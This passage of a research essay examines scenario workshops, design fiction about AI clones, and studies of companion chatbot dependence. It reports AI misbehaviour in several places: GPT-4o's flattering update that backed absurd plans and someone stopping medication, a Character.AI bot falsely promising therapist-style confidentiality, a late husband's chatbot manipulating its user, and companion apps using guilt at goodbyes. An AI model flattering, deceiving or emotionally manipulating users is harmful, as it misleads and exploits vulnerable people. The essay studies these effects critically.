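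Another criticism, from Van Oudheusden, is that such meetings may reproduce the views of whoever is already dominant, when they are supposed to help people learn from one another. te Kulve and Rip reply that some people dominate in any discussion, and that scenarios can expose the imbalance by showing who depends on whom. They add that organisers might include themselves and their own strategies in the scenarios, so that the group can discuss those too. The reply is fair but incomplete, because understanding why a retailer has the final say doesn't give a campaigner that power.

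Schot responds to the charge that CTA is undemocratic by saying that democracy was never its main purpose. CTA's criteria concern whether the design process changes, and he sees them as complementing the criteria for democratic participation. So a CTA workshop can't replace a public decision, and governments shouldn't present it as one. The Rotterdam participants had reason to feel misled if they thought they were helping to decide whether to build the harbour.

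The sponsors of CTA usually want the technology to succeed. NanoNed existed to strengthen Dutch nanotechnology, and a larger successor, NanoNextNL, continued the arrangement. According to the University of Twente, NanoNextNL had a budget of €250 million, of which €2.1 million went to the university's group studying technology and society. That share was close to the 1 percent of every subsidy programme that NOTA had once recommended setting aside for technology assessment. This funding gives researchers access to laboratories that an outside critic might never enter, but it also affects the questions they ask. Te Kulve and Rip's three packaging scenarios range from little nanotechnology to a lot, and none has people examine the technology carefully and decide they don't want it. Te Kulve and Rip note that promoters would see breaking the deadlock as the purpose of a workshop, and they ask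 organisers to keep the environment and product reliability on the agenda.

### Learning, changed plans and correct foresight

Most of the evidence for CTA is about learning, the easiest kind of success to show. Organisers could get stronger evidence without much difficulty by inviting twice as many people as they have room for, choosing who attends by lottery, and interviewing everyone afterwards. If the people who were not chosen had also changed their scenarios, less of the change among participants could be attributed to the workshop.

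A change in plans is a more important success. The best examples here are the meat-substitute research and the conditions added to the Rotterdam harbour, and both depend on Schot's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. He helped develop CTA, but he also reports its failures, which makes his account more believable.

CTA's record is weakest on predicting correctly, which its supporters mostly don't claim it does. But anyone who bases policy recommendations on numbers derived from scenarios, as Retèl and colleagues did, is relying on foresight and should expect others to check it. A later Dutch study made forecasts that are easier to check. In *A scenario‐drafting study to explore potential future implementation pathways*, Kramer, Rubio‐Alarcón and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experts in 2021 about blood tests that detect DNA from tumours. The experts estimated the probability that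 each scenario would come true in the Netherlands within five years.

The researchers also defined success: a test had to be in clinical guidelines, paid for, standardised between laboratories, available to all patients and offered to everyone who could benefit. In lung cancer, the experts' median estimate of the chance of success was 82 percent for tests that monitor treatment and 74 percent for tests that identify mutations to guide it. For screening healthy people, the medians were 25 percent in lung cancer and 4.5 percent in bowel cancer. The five years ended in autumn 2026, so anyone can now compare the estimates with what Dutch hospitals do.

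Even these numbers need to be read with care. The median chance that insurers would pay for the monitoring tests was 79 percent, lower than the 82 percent for overall success, even though overall success includes payment and so can't be more likely than payment alone. Different people may have answered the two questions, or experts may find a complete success story more convincing than any single step in it. Scenario workshops are especially prone to the second problem because good scenarios are convincing stories.

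The Dutch projects also suggest that CTA could help organisations that adopt AI. Van Merkerk's project took about nine months from its start to the last workshop. That is acceptable for a medical device that takes years to reach hospitals, but an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. Hospitals, schools and insurers change their systems more slowly, and they have to agree on who pays, who checks the results and who is responsible for errors. A mixed workshop like van Merkerk's would suit a hospital choosing an AI system for reading scans, especially if the hospital invited some doctors who didn't want the system.

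## AI copies of people: what design fiction foresaw

Workshops like van Merkerk's try to get decisions from people with the power to make them, while design fiction only asks its audience to argue about an imagined product. In the past few years, researchers have used design fiction to ask how people would feel about AI clones, programs that use a person's data to imitate that person's conversation, voice or appearance. Real clones spread during the same period, some of them made by criminals and schoolchildren, so the participants' worries can now be compared with what happened.

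### A prop that works only in the story

Films have long shown machines that nobody could build. David Kirby, who studies how films portray science, called such a machine a "diegetic prototype" in 2010, because it works within the world of the story (the diegesis). Some of the films he discussed persuaded audiences that space travel was necessary, workable and not too dangerous. *Anticipatory Ethnography* (Lindley, Sharma and Potts, 2014) traces how designers took up the idea. The novelist Bruce Sterling defined design fiction as the deliberate use of such prototypes to make a future believable. The designer Julian Bleecker had helped spread the approach with an essay in 2009. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who work in the wider field of speculative design, wrote in 2013 that the point was to "open up a space for discussion" rather than to show how things would be.

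On this view, it makes no sense to judge a design fiction by its accuracy, because the maker picks one future out of many and the audience knows it is invented.

This is a good defence of a film in a gallery, but Lindley and colleagues wanted more from design fiction. They thought it was immature and quoted Bleecker's 2013 admission that "I don't think we've figured it out". They proposed studying people's reactions to fictional worlds with the methods ethnographers use in real ones, so that designers could use the results to plan further ahead than ordinary fieldwork allows. If designers act on claims about the future, it matters whether those claims are right.

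Omissions matter most when a regulator or a company uses a design fiction to decide what to guard against. Readers will probably treat the participants' worries as a list of the main dangers. Preparing for a harm that never happens wastes some effort, but if the list omits a serious harm, the rules may omit it too. The studies of AI clones all end with advice to designers, so it seems fair to ask what their lists left out.

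### Twenty people and eight clones

For *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon, a team led from the University of British Columbia, showed 20 people of various ages and backgrounds eight imagined uses of AI clones. They asked how the participants would feel and how the clones might affect their relationships. In their summary for The Conversation, *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, the researchers group the answers under three fears.

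"Doppelganger-phobia" is the fear of one's own clone and of what others might do with it. Participants worried that the clone could exploit their identity or take their place. "Identity fragmentation" is the worry that a person with several copies is no longer unique. "Living memories" are clones of people the user already knows. Participants thought that such a clone might misrepresent the person, or that the user might become too attached to it. In *Are we entering a new age of AI-powered narcissism?* (Waite, 2023), Yoon says that a clone of someone who has died, or of a former partner, could confuse the user's memories or stop them from moving on.

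The researchers advised designers to put identity and authenticity first, to moderate clones, and to consider deleting users' data after a time, but they did not conclude that nobody should build clones. Yoon told Waite that the team was working with psychologists and psychiatrists on a mental-health chatbot that imitates its user, and *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) sets out a framework for designing them safely. Yoon recommended that people use such chatbots only with expert guidance. The fictions may have made the team more careful about what it built, an effect the method's defenders hope for.

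### A clone of your friend

Yoon and Kim also worked on *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025). The team and six student researchers thought up 12 ways a clone might act for its owner on social media, and the team kept the eight that seemed most likely to prompt discussion. One clone would chat with visitors to its owner's profile, another would like and comment on friends' posts, and a third would make up polite refusals to invitations.

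The 32 participants were aged 19 to 34. Fourteen of them discussed the eight ideas as possible owners of a clone. Six of these then each recruited three friends, who saw mock-ups with the owner's name on them and spent five minutes talking to a chatbot built with GPT-4 from 100 of the owner's messages. The six owners then read the conversations. This part went beyond design fiction because the chatbot was real, and it produced some of the best evidence in the study.

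One friend asked a clone for the worst film it had ever watched. It answered *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew the clone's owner had never seen it and would have chosen something much more particular. Another friend found a clone so much more enthusiastic than its owner that he compared the experience to being "catfished", or tricked by a fake profile. These details would have been hard to predict from a drawing of a chatbot.

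Owners liked the idea of keeping up with friends without scrolling all day. Their friends liked it less, and several said they would feel undervalued if somebody sent a clone to comment on their posts. Liu and colleagues report that authenticity was the most prominent concern, with people on both sides worried that they would no longer know what was genuine.

A few participants raised misuse. One owner thought clones could encourage "stalker tendencies", since a stranger could learn about someone by questioning their clone in secret. Another said a manipulator could use a clone to work out how its owner thinks. Most didn't mention misuse, because they assumed they would control what their clone knew. Liu and colleagues write that these outcomes are "easily avoided if the appropriate guardrails are put in place".

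That confidence depends on how the study defined a clone. Under its definition, the person a clone represents also owns and operates it. This excluded the most common form of abuse, copying someone without asking, before the interviews began.

### When the boss sends a copy

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on six two-hour workshops about "manager clone agents", which would imitate a particular manager and attend meetings, answer questions or approve requests on the manager's behalf. The participants were 13 managers and 10 workers, mostly from technology, design and media. They were 24 to 45 years old, and all but two were 33 or younger.

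Participants began each session by describing three to five real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had made a difference, then imagined a clone in the manager's place. They spent 15 minutes writing a story about one such future. As each participant presented their story, the others responded as if they were managers or workers in it. The organisers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge what managers said.

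Managers hoped clones would relieve them of some work. In one marketing manager's story, her avatar attended an important meeting on the day of a family emergency, with her main points loaded in advance. Participants also expected clones to pass messages up and down a hierarchy without distorting them, handle routine approvals, and advise junior staff when the manager was busy. Some workers thought they would ask a clone questions they would not dare ask the manager.

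Managers and workers worried mostly about blame, respect and jobs. One manager imagined returning from leave to a lot of blame for things his AI clone had said. Workers expected to be blamed if they followed a clone's advice and it turned out badly. They said a manager who sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting would be telling them that their work was unimportant. Another manager imagined that he could no longer remember his new employees' faces and that their work had become "just a schedule sheet on a screen". Several managers wondered what purpose they would serve if a clone could do their job.

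In one story about fraud, a worker discovers the goals of the manager's clone, Georgebot, and exploits them to "game the system to get my team more funds". The worker then moves to another company with an AI boss and plans to continue the embezzlement there. Other participants imagined staff searching a clone's memory for evidence against the manager. All of these schemes came from inside the company. The published findings mention neither outsiders imitating a manager to rob the firm nor sexual images.

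Hu and colleagues say they treated the exaggerations in the stories as showing how people imagine organisations, "not as predictions". But they also draw implications for design and policy, and some of their participants' ideas would make good rules, such as giving staff a right to deal with a human and requiring a person to review any decision to fire someone. These rules are worth adopting even if the stories never come true, because they protect something workers already value. But the workshops don't show that hurt feelings are the main risk of AI copies of managers.

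### What people did with copies

Some executives had clones before the workshops took place. Hu and colleagues list Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Eric Yuan of the video-call company Zoom; and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who showed an avatar in 2021. Companies have used such avatars for financial updates and routine messages to staff. Investors have funded the firms that make them, including $16 million for Delphi in June 2025. It is less clear how many ordinary managers have clones. Hu and colleagues cite an April 2025 survey in which 79 percent of 308 American managers said their companies used AI agents, but this covers agents of every kind.

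Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*, points out that clones "can wear the identity of someone we already know and trust". Criminals have exploited that trust since at least 2019, when a British energy company lost about €220,000 after a caller imitated the voice of its parent company's chief executive. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. In February 2025 fraudsters used a clone of the Italian defence minister's voice to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send them nearly €1 million.

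Chatbots of dead people also existed before the studies. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built one from the messages of a friend who had died. A 2013 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* had anticipated this with a story about a young woman who talks to a copy of her dead boyfriend. Waite describes a case from July 2023, three months after the study by Lee and colleagues came out. Nanea Reeves, a technology entrepreneur, had made a chatbot of her late husband. She found it comforting, but when she told it about her new boyfriend, it tried to manipulate her into leaving him. This is close to what participants meant by living memories. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that making a clone as faithful as possible to a dead person also makes it hard to disbelieve, which may not be good for someone in mourning. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025) include imitations of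 the dead in a long catalogue of systems that mimic people.

Sexual images are the largest of these abuses. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces added. Two years later, the security company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it could identify online were pornography made without consent. The tools then became easy enough for children to use. In a 2025 American survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, about one in eight young people knew someone targeted with fake nude images. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate includes images of people in revealing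 clothes, and the group could not tell how many showed real people who had not consented.

In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced that it began to apply on 2 December 2026.

| Use of AI copies | Publicly known since | What participants raised |
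|---|---|---|
| Executives' avatars | 2021 | Blame, neglected staff, managers who are no longer needed |
| Bots of the dead | 2016 | Attachment and distorted memories |
| Fraud with a copied voice or face | 2019 | Exploited identity in general terms; manipulation, from a few people; embezzlement by an insider |
| Sexual images without consent | 2017 | None in the findings of Liu and Hu; not one of the three fears in Lee's summary |

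Participants in Lee's study may have talked about sexual images or fraud under the heading of exploited identity. But a designer who read only the summary would learn that clones threaten a person's sense of self, not that most deepfakes were pornography.

A platform that followed the advice from all three studies would delete old data, let people control their own clones and let staff insist on a human manager. Apart from Lee's general call for moderation, little of this advice would help a girl whose classmate has put her photograph through an app, since she has no clone to control.

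### Do the omissions matter?

A defender of design fiction could reply that everyone already knew about fraud and fake pornography, so a 2025 workshop would have discovered nothing by pointing them out, and its time was better spent on less obvious problems, such as who takes the blame for a clone's promises. I think this is partly right.

The social effects that the workshops explored are real possibilities that a survey of known crimes would not have found, though it is too early to say whether they will be common. This defends the workshops only if readers know that the researchers set the known dangers aside, and none of the three studies presents its findings as a supplement to a list of known abuses. Liu and colleagues write that authenticity was the most prominent concern, which a reader could easily take as a ranking of the dangers.

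The history also suggests that regulators did not lack warning. The EU's ban arrived about nine years after the first deepfakes, and for most of that time anyone who looked could see what people were using the technology for. As with the chat channel in Strasbourg, people using a working tool for their own reasons revealed its uses sooner than any planned exercise did. For harms like this one, watching early users closely takes less effort and is more reliable than writing fiction.

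### Fifty-nine papers and no return visit

The clone studies belong to a fast-growing body of research that uses scenarios to explore the future of new technologies. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched the main digital library of computing research for such papers from 2015 to January 2025. They found 555 records, kept 59 and sorted them by purpose. Forty of the 59 appeared between 2022 and 2024, or about 13 a year, compared with about two a year up to 2020. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, 20 of them from 2022 or later.

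| Main purpose | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what people need and value | 22 | Journalists play a role-playing game about tools that detect deepfakes |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own futures | 12 | Young Black adults design technologies they would want |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | Computing students discuss *Black Mirror* |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | Software developers look for security threats in a role-playing game |
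| Explore reactions to a new product | 5 | People consider a contraceptive implant with a microchip |

Only 10 of the 59 papers mainly aimed to anticipate harm, so the field's defenders are right that most of it is not trying to forecast. Four of those 10 were about AI, and all four appeared in 2024, when the technology was already in wide use.

Barnett and colleagues report no paper that later compared its scenarios with events. They were not looking for such checks, and the evaluations they discuss consist of people reading scenarios and giving opinions. The review covers only one library, so follow-ups may exist elsewhere, and many of the papers are too recent to check. But the 2019 and 2020 papers on smart homes and privacy are old enough, and the ten papers about threats made claims that somebody could now score. Without such checks, researchers cannot learn which ways of running a workshop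 tend to find real dangers.

### Who is in the room

Barnett and colleagues also recorded who wrote the scenarios and how much say participants had. In 21 papers, participants only gave their opinions, usually on scenarios that experts had written. In five, participants owned the process and people without professional expertise wrote the scenarios. Non-experts wrote or judged the scenarios in about 64 percent of all the papers. Design fiction therefore often includes the public, and the harder problem is which members of the public come and what the organisers ask them to do.

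Researchers often recruit people they can easily reach. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues asked ten professional designers to react to a story about Idy, an AI agent that helps a design team find ideas. The designers could say how they would like to work with such an agent, which was what the researchers wanted to know, but they had no reason to think about how a dishonest client or a rival might use it.

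Including more women does not solve this by itself. Women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes, and 10 of the 14 people whom Liu and colleagues first interviewed as possible owners of clones were men, which may have made the subject less likely to come up. But 13 of the 23 participants in the manager workshops were women, and the subject is missing from those findings too. The task probably mattered more, because Hu and colleagues asked participants how work would change if a clone replaced a manager. It would also take some courage to bring up fake pornography of colleagues in a small group that included other people's managers. Participants also had no motive to misuse a clone, because nothing was at stake in these sessions, unlike at the Newcastle speed-dating evening.

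People seem to imagine misuse more easily after experiencing a copy. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), people listened to clones of their own voices from two companies. The more realistic clones seemed to increase their worries about misuse, while the more robotic ones caused few or none. Some participants were already anxious because of a presidential election, and not everyone shared the concern. Still, the result suggests that a written scenario or a sketch may not be vivid enough to make people think of a stranger using their voice.

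Children playing a game with AI doubles of themselves readily thought of misuse. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), one middle-school player said that companies or others could sell their information, "steal my identity, pretend to be me online". Another was frightened when the AI guessed that they liked dinosaurs, which they had never told it. Such abuse was common knowledge by then, so the children were recognising a known problem more than predicting one. But they also had in front of them a copy that somebody else had made, whereas the adults in Liu's study were imagining a helpful clone that they owned.

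Researchers can ask participants directly to imagine misuse. In one study that Barnett and colleagues review, participants developed "dark scenarios" about augmented reality, in which designers deceive users or harm them by accident. Another used scenarios in virtual reality to explore how someone might maliciously manipulate a user's perception. A workshop on clones could do the same by asking each participant who might copy a person without permission, and what the person copied would lose. It could also invite people who deal with the results and could draw on their own cases, such as fraud investigators, school counsellors and staff from helplines for victims of image abuse.

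## Companion chatbots and dependence

Most participants in the clone studies had to imagine how they would feel about a program that talked like a person. In the mid-1960s, people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could find out by typing to one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist there, had written ELIZA, now usually called the first chatbot, and he was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it.

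### ELIZA and the secretary

ELIZA looked for key words in what a person typed and turned the person's own sentence into a question. When it found none, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's statements back. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, and it became famous as a chatbot by accident.

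Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA in 1966 and an account of its users in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but after typing to it briefly, she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed to look through people's conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that he was most shocked by people's belief that the program understood their problems.

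ELIZA was a working program rather than a hidden person playing a machine, but it served the same purpose as an enactment. It gave people a crude companion about 50 years before companies could sell a convincing one, and users confided in it on their own initiative. The secretary's case also casts doubt on the popular safeguard of reminding users that they are talking to a machine, because she already knew that she was.

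Weizenbaum's warning had little effect, partly because other people welcomed what worried him. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested in 1966 that a similar program could treat patients where therapists were scarce. A program that people confide in within minutes also has obvious commercial appeal. Weizenbaum's book criticized the ambitions of AI research in general, so a developer who agreed with it would still not have known what to change.

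ELIZA's limits probably mattered most. It knew nothing about the world, and most people must have tired of it quickly. Anyone can check this, because *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and getting the program to run again. Weizenbaum had seen attachment, which can begin in minutes, but not dependence, and no product existed in which anyone could look for it. Researchers named the phenomenon the "ELIZA effect" and mostly treated it as a curious mistake that people make about computers.

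### Replika's users and 106 short stories

Replika is a companion app made by the company of Eugenia Kuyda, who had earlier built a chatbot based on her dead friend. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time the company blocked erotic conversations for everyone. Users wrote on forums that their companion had become cold or that they were grieving, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. Within weeks the company restored the old version for existing users. Forum posts can't show how common such distress was, but they show that some people had come to rely on one particular character and were hurt when it changed, even though the app still worked.

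Soon afterwards, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, paid Americans to write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about how personal chatbots might affect users or society. They recruited 135 people online. They dropped 15 who had written about something else, and another 14 withdrew after a detection program flagged their stories as possibly written by a chatbot. The remaining 106 were 37 years old on average, and more than half had a university degree.

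| What the stories described | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to individuals | 47 | 44.3% |
| Harms to individuals | 40 | 37.7% |
| Harms to society | 26 | 24.5% |
| Benefits to society | 5 | 4.7% |

Dependence and isolation appear in the stories, but Kieslich and colleagues do not count them separately. They list over-reliance as one of six kinds of harm to individuals and mention characters who became isolated in their conversations with chatbots. One writer imagined the birth rate falling as a result. The 40 stories about harm to individuals also cover lost jobs, cheating and useless customer service, so far fewer must be about dependence. Much of the over-reliance concerned skills, as when people stop thinking for themselves or lose a job by trusting a chatbot's poor work.

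Companionship also appeared among the benefits, and one writer thought chatbots could "provide a friend, an ear" for people in their worst moments. Both the hopes and the fears were reasonable, but a regulator needs to know how a comforting chatbot becomes harmful, and the published findings give little idea of that.

Writers who raised dependence deserve some credit for thinking of it themselves, since it was not among the four chatbot weaknesses listed in the instructions (inaccuracy, privacy, bias and poor grasp of context). The risk they identified was real but not new, because Replika's users had already been in the news. The researchers claim only that such stories can suggest where to look first.

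### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial that could measure dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which differed in the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and the daily topic. The topic was personal (what are you most grateful for?), impersonal (how did historical events shape technology?) or up to the participant.

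The table shows how people who spent more time with the chatbot differed from those who spent less at the end of the month. The last column gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use, after adjusting for people's earlier scores, age, gender and group.

| Measure | What a high score means | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
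| Socialising | More contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot, and distress without it | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that disrupts life | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

All four differences are small and in the worrying direction. The trial doesn't show that the chatbot caused them, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose month was going badly might well have both talked more and felt lonelier. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

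The results for the randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause. Text users ended up more dependent than voice users who spent the same time with the chatbot, although this advantage of voice faded with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. A designer staging a scene about dependence would probably have chosen an affectionate voice and an intimate topic, but dependence was highest under other conditions.

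In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that the tenth of trial participants who used ChatGPT most socialised less and became more dependent. They also ran automated classifiers over more than three million ordinary conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most almost never showed emotional cues such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a small minority did so in more than half of their conversations. A session with ten volunteers would probably include nobody from that minority.

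The trial may not have included many either. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and the researchers monitored for extreme use and found none. They also excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row. Most participants were people with ordinary lives who used a chatbot because they were paid to.

### Flattery, and the end of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, a month after the trial came out, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model the trial's participants had used. The new version flattered people. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting someone who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had given too much weight to immediate feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Small tests with real users had gone well. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt something was off, but its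 pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery.

Any short test that measures whether people are pleased has this weakness. The 2007 study of a foam-board house that praised tired parents had shown that people warm to compliments from a machine. A company that selects whatever users like in the first few minutes will therefore tend to select flattery and count it as a success. The MIT trial could not have predicted the update, because it did not vary how much the chatbot flattered people. But it had just given OpenAI evidence that the effects of use were worst among a minority of heavy users, which was a good reason to test personality changes over weeks.

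In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a confidant, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people.

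OpenAI had some warning of this. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and asked, among other things, how they would feel if the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others. The averages suggested that replacing a model would upset only a small percentage of users. That was correct, but it was a poor guide to what would happen, because a small percentage of users can still be many people, and some of them were very upset.

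### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its chatbots for months, died by suicide. Other families also sued, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases. The settlements did not establish how far the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

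Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the app. The deal covered 21 million user accounts and included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Other consideration brought the bid to over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A court was due to consider the deals on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

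Character.AI included users' private conversations among the assets it offered for sale or licence, a problem that a study of one user and one chatbot is unlikely to reveal. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test, described in a filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, in which one of the site's chatbots posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". One of the people who wrote stories for Kieslich and colleagues came close to anticipating this problem, warning that what people tell a chatbot "ultimately belongs to someone else".

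The lawsuits centre on minors, but the story writers and trial participants in these exercises were all adults.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, investigated what effects repeated use has that a single session does not. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations, to vary the model's warmth. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship.

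In one study, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Kirk and colleagues borrowed from addiction research the idea that dependence can form when people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

Something like this happened. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Users of the warm versions also became keener on having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points compared with users of the cold ones. After a single conversation, warmth had no detectable effect of this kind.

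The researchers also gave people the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took a little time. Of those who had used it for a month, 44 percent did so, making them about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to it once. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

In the long study, 23 percent of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis, and a month of using a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on people's emotional health. Still, a one-session test would have found only that people prefer a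 warm chatbot, the finding most likely to persuade a company to build one.

Short tests can detect the beginning of dependence. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had asked for a human. In data from the 28-day ChatGPT trial, daily personal conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI.

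This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found less dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. But they asked whether people craved the chatbot, while Shi and colleagues asked whom people would rather talk to. Someone can start taking their troubles to a chatbot instead of a friend without craving it, so a study that measures only craving will miss that change.

Some evidence points the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Any pleasant daily task may create a habit, so without another activity for comparison, researchers may attribute to the chatbot a habit that the daily routine created. But the same paper mentions an audit in which five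 of six companion apps used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. Researchers have no reason to build that into their own chatbots, so the commercial product may be worse than the one in the trial, as with the Minitel's paid hosts.

### A year of use, and two weeks without

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users so far, surveyed 1,182 adults who had chosen to use Character.AI themselves and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavier use at the start was associated with heavier use, more companionship and more confiding a year later, even among people who had not started using chatbots for company. Those who stayed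 most involved had lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

The links are weak, and their direction is uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people with fewer friends may have turned to chatbots. Nearly 63 percent of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users were less likely to return, so the group that matters most for dependence is again under-represented.

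To test whether AI use affects loneliness, rather than only the reverse, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away from regular users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The 14-day group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness remained.

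This is good evidence of displacement, which is one part of dependence. The effect is small, and it came from people asking a chatbot about work and shopping, which few dramatists would choose for a scene about loneliness. The other part of dependence is finding it hard to stop. Most participants evidently managed two weeks without AI, and afterwards they reported using it less than the comparison group did, although their usage records showed no clear difference. But the researchers admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That excluded anyone who couldn't bear to give it up, so the study can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

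### What a scene leaves out

The most obvious obstacle to acting out dependence is that it takes time to develop. The effects that Kirk and colleagues found after a month were mostly absent after one conversation.

Acting out a chatbot also gives users less privacy than a real one would. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him out of the room while she talked to ELIZA, but this method puts a researcher in the room, either playing the chatbot or watching from behind a screen. Fang and colleagues suggest that text users may have opened up more than voice users because typing is discreet. People also often confide late at night or in a crisis, when no study session is running.

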